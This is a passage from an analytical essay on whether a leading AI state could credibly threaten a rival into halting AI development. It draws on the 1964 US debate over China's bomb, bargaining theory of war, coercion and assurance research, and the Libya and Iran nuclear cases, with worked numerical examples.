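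His most important argument was that a Chinese bomb would change little. The United States could devastate China without suffering the same in return, so Chinese leaders would be foolish to use nuclear weapons first. They would want the weapons mostly to deter an attack on their own territory. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes his view that even intercontinental missiles would not remove this "basic asymmetry". He expected political effects, because China's neighbours might become readier to accommodate it, but he thought American reassurance could deal with that. If the bomb mattered so little, delaying it by a few years did not justify even a moderate risk of war.

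Others in the government disagreed. In October 1964 a Pentagon office warned that by 1980 any serious conflict with China might kill 100 million Americans. George Rathjens, an arms control official, pointed out that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than a similar loss would hurt China. He also thought Robert Johnson had underrated the benefit of discouraging other countries from seeking bombs. It is unclear how much any of this influenced the president. He received a short summary of Robert Johnson's views in May, but there is no sign he read the full study of an attack.

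China was about as cautious as Robert Johnson had predicted, and Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done much more harm than good. Rathjens was right about one thing, since India tested its own nuclear device in 1974. The decision not to attack also left China free to build the arsenal it began in 1964, which now includes missiles that can reach American cities. That arsenal is the main reason a military threat against Chinese data centres would be so hard to believe.

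### How far the reasons apply to AI

A leading state considering an attack on a rival's AI programme would probably know more about the largest data centres than Washington knew about its targets in 1964, but it might know less about what was happening inside them. The American analysts' main mistake was to watch for plutonium because other countries had used it. Similarly, a state that watched its rival's biggest data centres could miss a new method of training a powerful system on fewer chips.

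The expectation that the rival would rebuild also applies to AI. After an attack, the rival would still have most of its engineers, and copies of its models would survive unless the leader found them all. Chips might be harder to replace than the machinery in a uranium plant, especially under an embargo, so the delay could be substantial. But the rival would have strong reason to spread out its new data centres and put some underground.

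The risk of escalation is a much stronger reason for restraint now. Robert Johnson noted that once China had a stockpile of bombs, an attacker would also have to hit its airfields and missile sites to remove the risk of nuclear retaliation. Against today's Chinese forces, that would mean starting a nuclear war. The leader could instead strike only the data centres and hope that the rival held back. Johnson thought that a China with a handful of bombs would hold back, because it would want to keep them to deter further attacks. His reasoning is less reassuring now, because a state with several hundred warheads could use a few and still have a deterrent.

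A covert attack might lower the danger of retaliation. Robert Johnson considered sabotage the most politically feasible option, partly because China might choose not to admit that a raid had succeeded. A rival whose data centres were sabotaged could likewise keep quiet and avoid pressure to retaliate. After a public ultimatum, though, everyone would know whom to blame, and the rival's government would look weak if it did nothing. A private ultimatum would make it easier for the rival to keep quiet, as long as neither side leaked it.

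The leader would again have trouble finding a partner. Its allies could help by withholding chipmaking equipment, but none has the standing with Beijing that Moscow appeared to have in 1963. Harriman's plan depended on two powers that already had the bomb telling a third to stop, whereas in an AI ultimatum the second power would be the one receiving the demand.

Robert Johnson's claim that China's bomb would change little is the least likely to carry over to AI. By 1964 officials had almost two decades of experience with nuclear weapons and could compare what each side would be able to destroy. Officials today have no such experience with superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues suspect that policymakers will dismiss it as science fiction until they see concrete evidence, which would make preventive war less likely. But a government that issued an AI ultimatum would presumably have already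 decided that its rival's success would matter a great deal.

### If leaders expected to lose permanently

Such a government might accept risks that President Johnson refused. Rendall and colleagues note that states have started preventive wars because they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. Kennedy had risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba nine months before he sent Harriman to sound out Khrushchev about China's bomb. He called a nuclear China a menace, but he also said publicly that it was still years from becoming a full nuclear power. That left time for him to look for a partner and for Johnson to change his mind about the danger.

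A simple comparison shows what would have to change for a state to carry out the threat. Suppose an attack reduces the chance that the rival gains permanent dominance by d and causes a nuclear war with probability r. Let L be the leading state's loss if the rival becomes dominant, and W its loss from the war. Ignoring every other cost, the leading state prefers to attack when dL > rW, or r < dL/W. If the attack would cut the rival's chance of dominance from 30 to 20 per cent, and the leading state considers the rival's dominance half as bad as nuclear war, it would accept up to a 5 per cent risk of war. If it considers that dominance only a twentieth as bad, the limit falls to 0.5 per cent. Robert Johnson in effect told his government that L was small, whereas people who expect superintelligence to settle who rules the world think it is very large.

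The same belief makes a delay more valuable. A bomb in 1969 would have been worth about as much to China as a bomb in 1964, so the United States had little reason to fight for a five-year delay. If the first state to build a superintelligence could keep all others from catching up, even one year might decide the outcome. A rival that had to rebuild would then finish too late.

This is a serious objection to reading 1964 as proof that leaders never attack. It is less persuasive for a leader that is comfortably ahead, because its rival is already unlikely to overtake it and an attack would reduce that chance only slightly. Such a leader could keep working and protect its own systems. The fear of permanent defeat fits a state that is behind, or one whose lead is shrinking fast. A leader whose lead is shrinking might well mean its threat, but it would have less time to wait for the rival to comply.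 It would also need to know that its lead was disappearing, and rapid AI progress inside the rival's laboratories might be as hard to see as the uranium at Lanzhou.

The calculation also depends on what the rival believes. If its government also thinks the contest will be final, it will see an attack on its data centres as an attempt to defeat it for good, and will have more reason to retaliate with full force. The belief that raises L for the leader therefore raises r as well. Whether the threat becomes more credible depends on which rises faster. The events of 1964 don't show which would, because neither Washington nor Beijing thought that China's first bomb would decide the Cold War.

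## Why a weaker rival may still refuse

A rival might believe the leader's threat and still refuse the demand. Political scientists often explain such refusals with the bargaining model of war, which treats fighting as a failure to reach a deal. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) addresses why states fight even though fighting is costly. Because of those costs, under most conditions there should be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting, even if one side is much stronger.

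Suppose the thing in dispute is worth 1. The leader would win a fight with probability p, and the fighting itself would cause losses of k to the leader and c to the rival. The leader can then expect p − k from a fight and the rival 1 − p − c, so both do better with any settlement that gives the leader more than p − k but less than p + c. If p is 0.7 and each side's losses are 0.1, they should be able to agree on any split that gives the leader between 60 and 80 per cent. The leader's strength gets it better terms but doesn't explain why the two would fail to agree.

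Fearon finds two convincing explanations for war. One is that governments have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. The other is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a deal to fighting, but one of them would later have reason to break it and no higher authority can enforce it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both explanations to a race for superintelligence and treats commitment as the more serious problem.

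### Concessions that shift the balance of power

Commitment problems can arise when one side demands something that is a source of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted Finland to cede some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press them for more, and the Winter War followed. Fearon thinks Stalin's inability to commit himself to not demanding more may have contributed to a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

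An AI programme is a source of power in the same way, so by halting, the rival would lose the programme's benefits and some of its ability to resist the next demand. A one-sided halt could be worse than giving up land, because the leader would keep gaining while it lasted. But the rival could restart its programme if the leader broke its word, whereas Finland could hardly have taken the islands back. Restarting would help less the longer the halt had lasted.

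Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large a shift in power has to be to cause a war. The bargaining surplus is what remains of the stake after each side has received as much as it could get by fighting now. If the amount the rising side could get by fighting will grow by more than this surplus from one period to the next, the declining side does better to fight at once. For governments that care a great deal about the future, this happens when the rising side's chance of winning would increase by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the stake that fighting would destroy.

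An increase of just over 11 percentage points is enough if fighting would destroy a tenth of the stake, but no increase is large enough if it would destroy half. On this reasoning, a rival that faced certain nuclear war would accept even very bad terms. A nuclear-armed rival that refuses is therefore betting that the leader won't carry out its threat, or will carry it out only in a limited way.

Splitting a concession into small pieces can prevent a war without protecting the weaker side. Powell discusses a later model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory and each small transfer changes the odds of winning only slightly. The states never fight, but the stronger one makes a series of demands, each as large as the weaker one will accept, until the weaker one has no more than it could have expected from fighting at the beginning. Bargaining can break down if a single piece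 of land, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds sharply. A rival might therefore accept a short pause if it expected AI to shift the balance smoothly, but even a short pause could be too dangerous if it expected one breakthrough to be decisive.

Learning more about a rival's aims can make a state less willing to settle. Powell points out that Britain and France made larger and larger concessions in the 1930s while they were unsure how much Hitler wanted. By August 1939 the British government was much surer of his aims and less willing to settle. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote a few days before the war, "I don't see any way of accommodating him." A weaker state that discovered the leading AI state wanted permanent dominance would likewise have more reason to refuse its demand.

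### A worked example

The numbers below are invented to illustrate how much a threat can reduce the rival's reluctance. The stake is again 1. The leader would win a conflict with probability p = 0.7, and conflict would reduce the rival's payoff by c = 0.1. If the rival refuses to halt, the leader carries out its threat with probability q = 0.5. If the leader does nothing, the rival catches up and gets half the stake, v = 0.5.

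Refusing is then worth q(1 − p − c) + (1 − q)v, which is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35.

Suppose instead that the rival accepts a one-sided halt. The leader keeps developing, and its chance of winning a later conflict rises to p′ = 0.9. The leader can then demand anything the rival would rather give up than fight for, which leaves the rival with 1 − p′ − c = 0. To make complying as attractive as refusing, the leader would have to provide compensation or guarantees worth 0.35.

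Under a mutual halt, the leader's chance of winning stays at 0.7. The leader can push the rival down to 0.2 but no further, so the rival needs only another 0.15.

| Chance that the leader carries out its threat | Value of refusing | Extra needed for a one-sided halt | Extra needed for a mutual halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| q = 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

When the threat becomes certain, the rival is just willing to accept a mutual halt with nothing extra, but it still needs an extra 0.2 to accept a one-sided halt. In general, a one-sided halt requires an extra (1 − q)(v − w) + (p′ − p), where w = 1 − p − c is what the rival could expect from a conflict today. A more credible threat shrinks the first term, which reflects the rival's hope that the leader will leave it alone. It doesn't affect the second, which reflects what the leader could do to the rival after a halt.

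A deal is still possible in principle. If conflict would also take 0.1 from the leader, the leader can expect 0.55 when the rival refuses. If the rival halted alone and the leader gave it 0.35, the leader would keep 0.65, so it would gain and the rival would lose nothing. But once the leader's chance of winning reaches 0.9, it can stop giving the rival anything. The rival can foresee this, so a promise of later transfers is not enough.

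A rival that hopes to catch up also loses from a mutual halt, because the halt preserves the leader's advantage. If the rival expected to overtake the leader and get 0.8 of the stake, it would need an extra 0.3 to accept a mutual halt at q = 0.5, and an extra 0.5 to accept a one-sided halt.

### Whether distrust is enough to prevent a deal

*Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* (Debs 2024) argues that a stronger state's untrustworthy promises are not a good explanation for war. In its model, two states bargain twice, and the weaker one knows that if it reveals weakness in the first round, the stronger one will demand more in the second. The weaker state can make up for this expected loss without fighting, by holding out for better terms in the first round.

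Debs also questions Sechser's explanation that powerful challengers have a poor record because their targets resist to look tough in future disputes. In Sechser's model, this resistance depends on the weaker side thinking future disputes are more likely than the stronger side does, and Debs sees no clear reason why the weaker side would think so.

In the worked example, Debs's solution would be for the leader to hand over 0.35 before the rival halts. The difficulty is finding something suitable to give. Advanced chips would be valuable to the rival, but they would also help it resume training. Money would avoid that problem, but it might not keep its value. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure adversaries about its AI lead, notes that if AI brought enormous economic growth, sums that look large today might come to seem trivial.

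Debs explains wars between unequal states differently. The stronger side may prefer to crush its opponent so that it never has to make concessions again. Similarly, a state leading in AI might prefer a cyberattack to paying compensation if it thought the attack would end its rival's programme.

Patell and Guest give other reasons to think the commitment problem may be milder than in the example. A rival may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get one, or that the United States would use one to threaten the rival's survival. Suppose the rival thinks there is only an even chance that a one-sided halt would raise the leader's probability of winning to 0.9, and otherwise expects it to stay at 0.7. It then needs 0.25 rather than 0.35. The rival might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case a guarantee would only have to last until then.

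The article *Peaceful Uncertainty* models war between states that are unsure how power will shift. It finds that commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than standard models predict. Those models assume that states can foresee shifts in power, but in practice states have to estimate them from past and present capabilities. Forecasts of AI's effect on military power are probably even less reliable, so both governments might have room to compromise. But a rival that saw a small chance of permanent defeat could still consider a one-sided halt too risky.

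### Agreeing and then cheating

The rival could also agree to halt and continue in secret. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) study states that try to shift the balance of power by investing in their armed forces. If everyone can see the investment, the threat of a preventive war deters it and peace prevails. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to present its adversaries with a finished weapon. They know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

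Extending the worked example shows how this could affect an AI halt. Suppose that the rival agrees, keeps training at a hidden site and escapes detection with probability u. If it escapes, it gets 0.5, as it would if the leader had left it alone. If the leader catches it, the leader carries out its threat for certain and the rival gets 0.2. Cheating is worth more to the rival than open refusal if u is greater than 1 − q. The rival therefore needs a better than even chance of escaping detection when q is 0.5, but any chance above zero is enough when q is 1. A more credible threat might thus lead the rival to accept falsely instead of refusing openly, and outsiders would have trouble telling false acceptance from real compliance if the rival could hide a site with tens of thousands of chips.

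A leader that expected cheating might attack a rival that had stopped but, like Iraq, could not prove it. A rival that feared this would need still larger guarantees.

### What the example leaves out

The example treats AI as a prize for the two states to divide and leaves out the possibility that a system neither can control would harm both. Suppose that if both continue, there is a 60 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves each side with nothing. Being left alone is then worth 0.2 to the rival instead of 0.5. At q = 0.5, refusing is also worth 0.2, so the rival would accept a mutual halt without compensation. A one-sided halt would be less attractive, because the leader's laboratories could still cause the disaster. Both governments would have to believe in the danger, though, and a rival might suspect the leader of exaggerating it.

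Fearon also deliberately leaves out domestic politics. He treats each state as a single actor and sets aside rulers who would enjoy the benefits of a fight while others bore its costs. A ruler who expected to lose power after a public surrender might refuse terms that were good for the country. Patell and Guest point out that the leading state's intentions can also change, either when new people take office or when the same people gain far more power. A rival might therefore distrust the leading state's promise even if it believed the current president was sincere.

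Governments may also misjudge their chances. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his country had an even chance if it attacked at once. Russia refused to make real concessions, and Japan went to war. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own reformed army, but it couldn't have corrected Russia's estimate without weakening its plan of attack. A leading state with a secret way into its rival's data centres would have a similar problem. If the rival put the leading state's chance of winning at 0.5 rather than 0.7, refusing would be worth 0.45 to the rival instead of 0.35.

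Both sides can rationally be optimistic about a war. In Debs's account of unequal wars, the stronger side hopes that its enemy will collapse after the initial battle, while the weaker side hopes to survive it and outlast its opponent's will to fight. He illustrates this with the Pacific War of 1941–1945. In an AI dispute, the leader might hope to cripple the rival's programme with one attack, while the rival might expect to rebuild and doubt that the leader would attack again.

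### How long the leader has

Coercion over nuclear weapons has usually taken years. The main exception is the Cuban missile crisis, which lasted thirteen days. For about twenty months, Washington considered threatening China's nuclear programme. American sanctions against South Africa's programme lasted seven years, and Iraq spent almost twelve years under sanctions between the Gulf War and the invasion of 2003. These periods measure different things, so their average would mean little, but all except the Cuban crisis are longer than most estimates of today's AI lead.

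Those estimates mostly compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, so the comparison roughly shows how far China is behind. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its general capabilities index. The gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap between open and closed models had widened slightly since October 2025.

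Cyber skills matter more to a leader that plans to threaten data centres. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. By October 2026, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's own cyber index was six to seven months behind, according to Epoch's *Open-weight models*.

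These figures measure only part of the gap between the United States and China. Both countries have closed models, and outsiders may not have tested the most capable systems in either. The figures also leave out how many chips each country has for training and running its next models. A company that can match an older model might be unable to overtake the newest one, especially if it relies on copying.

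*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied fully to Epoch's general index, the four-month gap would be nearly eight months. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, also calls Epoch's index and the US government's comparisons incomplete, because they test models in simple standard set-ups rather than with the software tools that developers train them to use.

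If a leader is six months ahead, its rival will reach the leader's present level in six months, although the leader will have advanced further by then. A leader that wanted to prevent its rival from ever building a particular dangerous system would therefore have about six months from the day it built one itself. A ninety-day deadline would use up half of that time, and a chip embargo would work too slowly to have much effect in the remaining three months. The leader would have to rely on faster threats, such as cyberattacks or air strikes. The rival could gain a great deal by prolonging the talks.

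A one-sided halt also hurts the rival more, in relative terms, when the leader's lead is short. If the rival is six months behind and stops for six months while the leader continues at the same pace, the rival ends up twelve months behind. It might later close some of that gap quickly by learning from what the leader had published or sold. Until then, it would face a leader that had just become considerably stronger.

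There is some historical evidence that states gaining power relative to a rival make more threats. *Rivalry, Uncertainty, and Militarized Compellent Threats* (Atkinson, Jackson and Williford, 2021) used Sechser's data to study pairs of rival states between 1918 and 2001. The more relative power a state had gained in the previous year, the more likely it was to threaten its rival. The yearly probability of a threat was 1.15 per cent after an unusually large loss of relative power and 1.77 per cent after an unusually large gain (two standard deviations either side of the average). This is a 54 per cent increase, but threats remained rare.

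These results modestly support the rival's fear of further demands. They concern how often states make military threats, not how often those threats succeed, and they measure power with a general index of national capabilities that does not account for AI. Atkinson and colleagues also found that the odds of receiving a threat were about 80 per cent lower for states with nuclear weapons, other things being equal. A nuclear-armed rival would therefore have some protection from later demands, unless the leader used the halt to develop a way of neutralising the rival's arsenal.

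## The promise that must come with the threat

Before giving up its AI programme, a rival would have to decide whether to trust the leader to leave it alone afterwards. The leader's assurance matters as much as its threat, because a rival that expects the same punishment either way has no reason to comply.

In Schelling's model, the rival gives in only when q > (1 + fX)/(1 + X), where q is the chance of punishment for continuing and f is again the chance of punishment after complying. A leader that tries to raise q may raise f as well.

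Suppose X is 9 and the rival puts q at 50 per cent and f at 40 per cent. The rival will comply. If the leader then moves forces into position, and this raises q to 60 per cent and f to 58 per cent, the rival will refuse, even though the threat has become more believable.

### Why strength gets in the way

In Sechser's figures on military threats, strong states did worse than weak ones. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) proposes an explanation using a formal model of crisis bargaining. A state that gives in may get a reputation for giving in and attract more demands, so it loses more by complying than the thing the challenger asked for. A challenger that understood this could offer a side payment or ask for less, and the target would then accept. But Sechser argues that military strength makes a challenger more likely to underestimate what the target would lose in reputation, and so to offer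 too little. He illustrates this with Finland's refusal of Stalin's demands in 1939, though a single case can't show how common the mechanism is.

*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that a target refuses because it expects the challenger to demand more whether or not it complies, so it may as well keep what it has. A powerful challenger is more likely to win a war, which makes its threats more believable but its promises of restraint less so. Power could therefore either help or hurt coercion overall. The paper proposes that states build a reputation for restraint by keeping their agreements and not making further demands of those who have complied.

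They tested this in March 2018 on 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis in 2025. In it, China demands that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu (Senkaku) Islands, which Japan administers, and threatens to put pressure on American forces nearby. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. Some also read that China had kept a recent territorial agreement with Vietnam, and others that it had pressed Vietnam for more.

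Chinese superiority made the threat more credible by 0.40 points on a five-point scale and the assurance less credible by 0.18 points. A record of restraint made the assurance more credible by 0.34 points, had no detectable effect on the threat's credibility, and made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist.

On balance, power helped China in this experiment, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the promise. Cebul and colleagues suggest that power might do more harm than good for a state whose threats people already believe, but they did not test this. The effects were also small compared with the differences between respondents, and ordinary Americans imagining the loss of an ally's islands are very different from a government deciding whether to give up its own programme.

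In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, Pauly (2024) uses the term "assurance dilemma" for the way that steps a coercer takes to make its threat more credible make its promise not to punish a target that complies less credible. He applies this to the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) adds the cases of South Africa, Iraq and Libya, drawing on archives, interviews and tapes of Saddam Hussein's meetings with his advisers.

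The book's introduction, *When Do Threats Work?*, explains why even a sincere coercer may punish a target that has complied. The coercer may have attached several demands to one punishment, so that meeting one brings no relief. South Africa's leaders refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue anyway. Other governments, or the coercer's own legislature, may want more than the coercer does and be able to punish the target themselves. Pauly calls them spoilers. The target's concessions may also reveal something that makes the coercer angrier. Iraq admitted only what it thought its opponents already knew, and stopped conceding once Saddam decided his choice was between "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

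To address these causes, Pauly recommends that the coercer give each demand its own penalty, control the spoilers or keep them out of the talks, and tell the target how much it already knows. In his four cases, concessions tended to follow stronger assurances more closely than stronger threats. His concluding chapter, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, interprets the Cuban missile crisis the same way, citing research in Russian archives that Khrushchev was ready to withdraw the missiles in return for Kennedy's pledge not to invade Cuba, without the secret trade of American missiles in Turkey. In 1941, by contrast, Roosevelt added conditions each time Japan offered concessions, and Japan's leaders concluded that the oil embargo would never end.

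Pauly already knew how each case ended when he judged how credible the assurances looked to the target, which is one weakness of this method. His table for Libya rates the assurance as low or lower at every date he scores until December 2003, when Libya gave in. Those ratings may be accurate, but readers have to rely on the history behind them.

### Libya, 1986–2011

Muammar Gaddafi began seeking a nuclear weapon in 1970, the year after he took power. In January 1986 the Reagan administration imposed comprehensive sanctions on Libya, mainly because of its support for terrorism. That April, after Libyan-backed terrorists bombed a West Berlin nightclub, American aircraft attacked Libya and hit one of Gaddafi's homes. *They Will Laugh at Us*, Pauly's chapter on the case, finds that the raid made American military threats credible but produced no nuclear concessions, because Gaddafi concluded,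 correctly, that Washington wanted to remove him. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. The United States and Britain held Libya responsible.

Bargaining became possible once Washington stopped demanding the end of the Libyan regime. From 1998, UN sanctions were tied to the Lockerbie bombing and American sanctions to Libya's weapons, so Libya could settle one dispute at a time. In 1999 it handed over two Lockerbie suspects for trial, and secret talks with the Clinton administration followed.

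Libya approached Britain about its weapons in March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. Prime Minister Tony Blair persuaded President George W. Bush to explore the offer, and a small group of British and American officials, mostly from the intelligence services, held the talks. Secrecy kept out likely spoilers, including Israeli leaders and hawkish American advisers. Libya admitted little until British and American spies revealed how much they had learned about the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who had sold Libya bomb designs and enrichment equipment. When American troops captured Saddam that December, Gaddafi nearly backed out, but another phone call persuaded him to go ahead.

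On 19 December Libya announced that it would disclose and dismantle its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, limit its missiles to a range of 300 kilometres and admit inspectors at once. It also agreed to describe its dealings with the nuclear black market, according to Ploughshares' *How We Dodged Libya's Nuclear Bullet*. In return Gaddafi wanted Western trade and investment, and a US promise not to try to overthrow him. Cebul and colleagues report that he asked for this promise repeatedly and received it before dismantling anything. Washington lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

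Supporters and critics of both governments soon argued about what had worked. Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney credited the invasion of Iraq, and Cheney stressed that Libya's announcement came five days after Saddam's capture. Martin Indyk, who had led the talks under Clinton, replied that Libya's disarmament had not required a war in Iraq. Libya's prime minister said his government had simply studied the country's interests. According to the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, Libyan officials felt humiliated by stories that they had been frightened into the deal, and pointed out that they had entered the talks before the invasion.

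Jentleson and Whytock, in *Who "Won" Libya?*, compare three periods of coercion against Libya. It failed under Reagan, had mixed results from 1989 to 1998, and succeeded from 1999 to 2003. They credit the success to a balance of force and diplomacy that the earlier periods lacked. The coercers sought only to change Libya's policies, linked each reward to a concession, and kept the threat credible. Libya's internal politics mattered too, because coercion works better when a country's elites pass the pressure on to the regime instead of blocking it.

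This comparison counts against the claim that force alone persuaded Libya to give up its programme, since the bombing of 1986 led to more defiance. Pauly adds that the invasion of Iraq sharply increased the threat in March 2003, yet Libya held out for nine more months. But he accepts that the invasion helped prompt Gaddafi to explore a deal, and by December the threat, the sanctions and the promise were all in place. Nobody can say whether the promise would have been enough without the invasion. Libya also gave up far less than a country with a successful AI industry would. Gaddafi believed that his programme was a few years from a bomb, but his scientists had trouble assembling what he had bought.

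In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and he used the army against them. The UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and American, British and other aircraft attacked his troops. Rebels killed him in October. Pauly considers this a breach of the promise of 2003, while Cebul and colleagues say only that the United States "arguably" reneged. The intervention had nothing to do with weapons, and Bush and Blair had both left office, but a promise gives a target little safety if it lapses when a new dispute arises or a new leader takes office. North Korea has since cited Libya as a reason to keep its own weapons.

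The damage was only partial. Iran agreed to a deal limiting its nuclear programme four years after Gaddafi's death, although the United States left the deal in 2018.

### What the leader in AI would have to promise

All three of Pauly's problems would arise in an AI ultimatum. The United States restricts chip sales to China for several reasons, so a halt in AI training might bring no relief. Congress could refuse to lift them, and an ally that makes chipmaking equipment could keep its own restrictions. A rival that declared its data centres might reveal some that the leader did not know about, and then face new demands.

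Pauly notes that relief from sanctions is harder to promise than restraint in using force, because the coercer has to act to lift sanctions but only has to refrain from attacking. He argues that the best threat is one the coercer can no longer carry out once the target complies. A threat to sabotage training runs partly fits this description, since a rival that has stopped training has no runs to sabotage. But the leader would still have its own AI systems, which a rival that had halted alone would fear most.

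Patell and Guest examine how the United States could promise restraint, by which they mean a decision not to threaten an adversary's survival even if AI made it easy. They want to stop rivals from attacking out of fear while the United States builds powerful AI, which is less demanding than persuading a rival to halt. The rival they consider also keeps its own programme and may catch up, whereas a rival that had halted could not, so it would need the promise to last as long as the halt.

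In their model, a leader is either restrained or aggressive, and the rival can't tell which. The rival learns nothing when the leader spends money that is gone whether or not it keeps its promise, because an aggressive leader would spend it too to avoid being attacked first. A penalty for breaking the promise can work, but only if the penalty, m, is at least as large as the leader's gain from domination, V. Ordinary embarrassment is unlikely to be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a state that dominated the world would care less about what other governments thought.

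The measures below are a selection from their study, with their assessment of each.

| Measure | How it would reassure a rival | How strong Patell and Guest think it is |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | Shows American priorities over time | Useful support, but talk is cheap |
| Writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how AI systems should behave | The systems would resist helping to subjugate a country | A signal; a guarantee would need unsolved technical advances |
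| Chips that block certain capabilities | The systems could not do the most threatening work | Perhaps years away, and ordinary research could still produce weapons |
| Officials with a record of restraint | Suggests that they would not exploit an advantage | Probably weak alone |
| More power for Congress over first strikes and covert action | Makes a broken promise more politically damaging | Helpful if the law covers brief attacks without troops |
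| Escrow: valuable assets in a third party's hands | The leader loses them if it breaks its word | Among the more promising signals, but the sum may be too small |
| Weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | The leader could not use them to strike first | Potentially a real guarantee, but hard to verify and open to deception |
| Automatic loss of key assets after a first strike | Punishes the leader without anyone's decision | Speculative, with a risk of disastrous false alarms |

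They think no single measure that the United States could adopt soon would be adequate, though several together might be. They also think it very unlikely that Washington would accept the last three today. Even the whole package might fail if a rival were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it.

Some of these measures would also weaken an ultimatum. A leader whose weapons could only respond to aggression could not carry out a threat to attack the rival's data centres, because that would be a first strike. A leader that wanted to compel a halt would instead have to make a conditional promise not to attack if the rival complied. The rival would then have to trust the leader's judgement of whether it had complied.

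### Later governments and later systems

A promise to a rival that halts AI development would have to hold after the leaders who made it have left office. A ten-year halt would span at least two American presidential elections. A treaty or a law would make the promise harder to drop, but a later government could still withdraw from the treaty or repeal the law.

The leader's AI systems raise a similar problem, because each generation helps to build the next. A system that refuses to help subjugate another country offers little reassurance if it will help design a successor without that restriction. Patell and Guest consider requiring every system to pass the restriction on to its successor, but developers can't yet make even one generation follow such rules reliably. If each generation had a 95 per cent chance of preserving the restriction, the chance that it survived ten generations would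 be about 60 per cent.

A restriction that no one could remove would have its own dangers. Developers may need to change an AI system's goals if it turns out to be unsafe, and a technique for making restrictions permanent could lock in bad principles as easily as good ones. A leader that issued its ultimatum because it feared losing control of AI would be especially reluctant to give up the ability to correct its own systems.

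### What could make the promise hold

A third country could hold collateral from the leader, although it could not protect a great power from the leader the way a superpower protects an ally. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. The chips would stay there indefinitely, so the leader could not wait until they were returned and then break its promise. A leader strong enough to dominate its rival might also be able to take the chips by force, though it would have to strike both countries at once.

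Shared control would go further. The leader's largest data centres might run only while officials from both countries consented, much as nuclear weapons have locks that prevent unauthorised use. The rival could then respond to a broken promise without waiting for a third party. But it could also shut down the leader's systems during an unrelated quarrel, and it would have no control over a data centre the leader had hidden.

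The rival needs to trust the leader less if some benefits arrive early. If the leader lifts some restrictions before the rival closes anything, the rival has gained something even if the rest never comes. Jentleson and Whytock warn against giving too much too soon, because the target might take the benefits and keep its programme. Early benefits also don't stop the leader from becoming strong enough to make new demands.

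Limits on the leader's own programme deal with that danger more directly. If the leader also stops training more capable systems, it gains less power during the halt, and the rival has less need to guess what a future president or AI system would do with that power. The rival would still have to verify that the leader had stopped, and the leader would have to give up much of the advantage it may have issued the ultimatum to protect.

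## Pressure over two decades: Iran

Since 2003, Iran has faced demands to stop enriching uranium, backed at different times by trade sanctions, sabotage and bombing. Because the same regime has responded to several versions of this demand, the case partly avoids the selection problem that affects comparisons between countries.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent, most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb needs about 90 per cent. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it in gas form, and the same machines can make fuel for either use. Iran has always described its programme as civilian, and an AI rival could describe its data centres the same way. Most of the work comes early. Going from 60 to 90 per cent takes only about 1 per cent of the work needed to reach 90 per cent from natural uranium.

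The table gives approximate figures for the main turning points. The last column shows the estimated time Iran would have needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Building the bomb itself would have taken additional time.

| Date | Centrifuges installed | Enriched uranium | Time to material for one bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2003 | About 160, in a pilot plant | No declared stock | Years |
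| Late 2007 | About 3,000 | A small stock below 5 per cent | About a year, if the machines ran well |
| Late 2013 | About 19,000 | Several tonnes below 5 per cent and about 200 kg near 20 per cent | Two to three months |
| 2016, under the nuclear deal | 6,104 | At most 203 kg, at no more than 3.67 per cent | About a year |
| June 2025 | Almost 22,000 | 9,875 kg, of which 441 kg was at up to 60 per cent | A week or two |
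| Late 2026 | Unknown | Unverified | No reliable estimate |

### Two suspensions and an offer, 2003–2005

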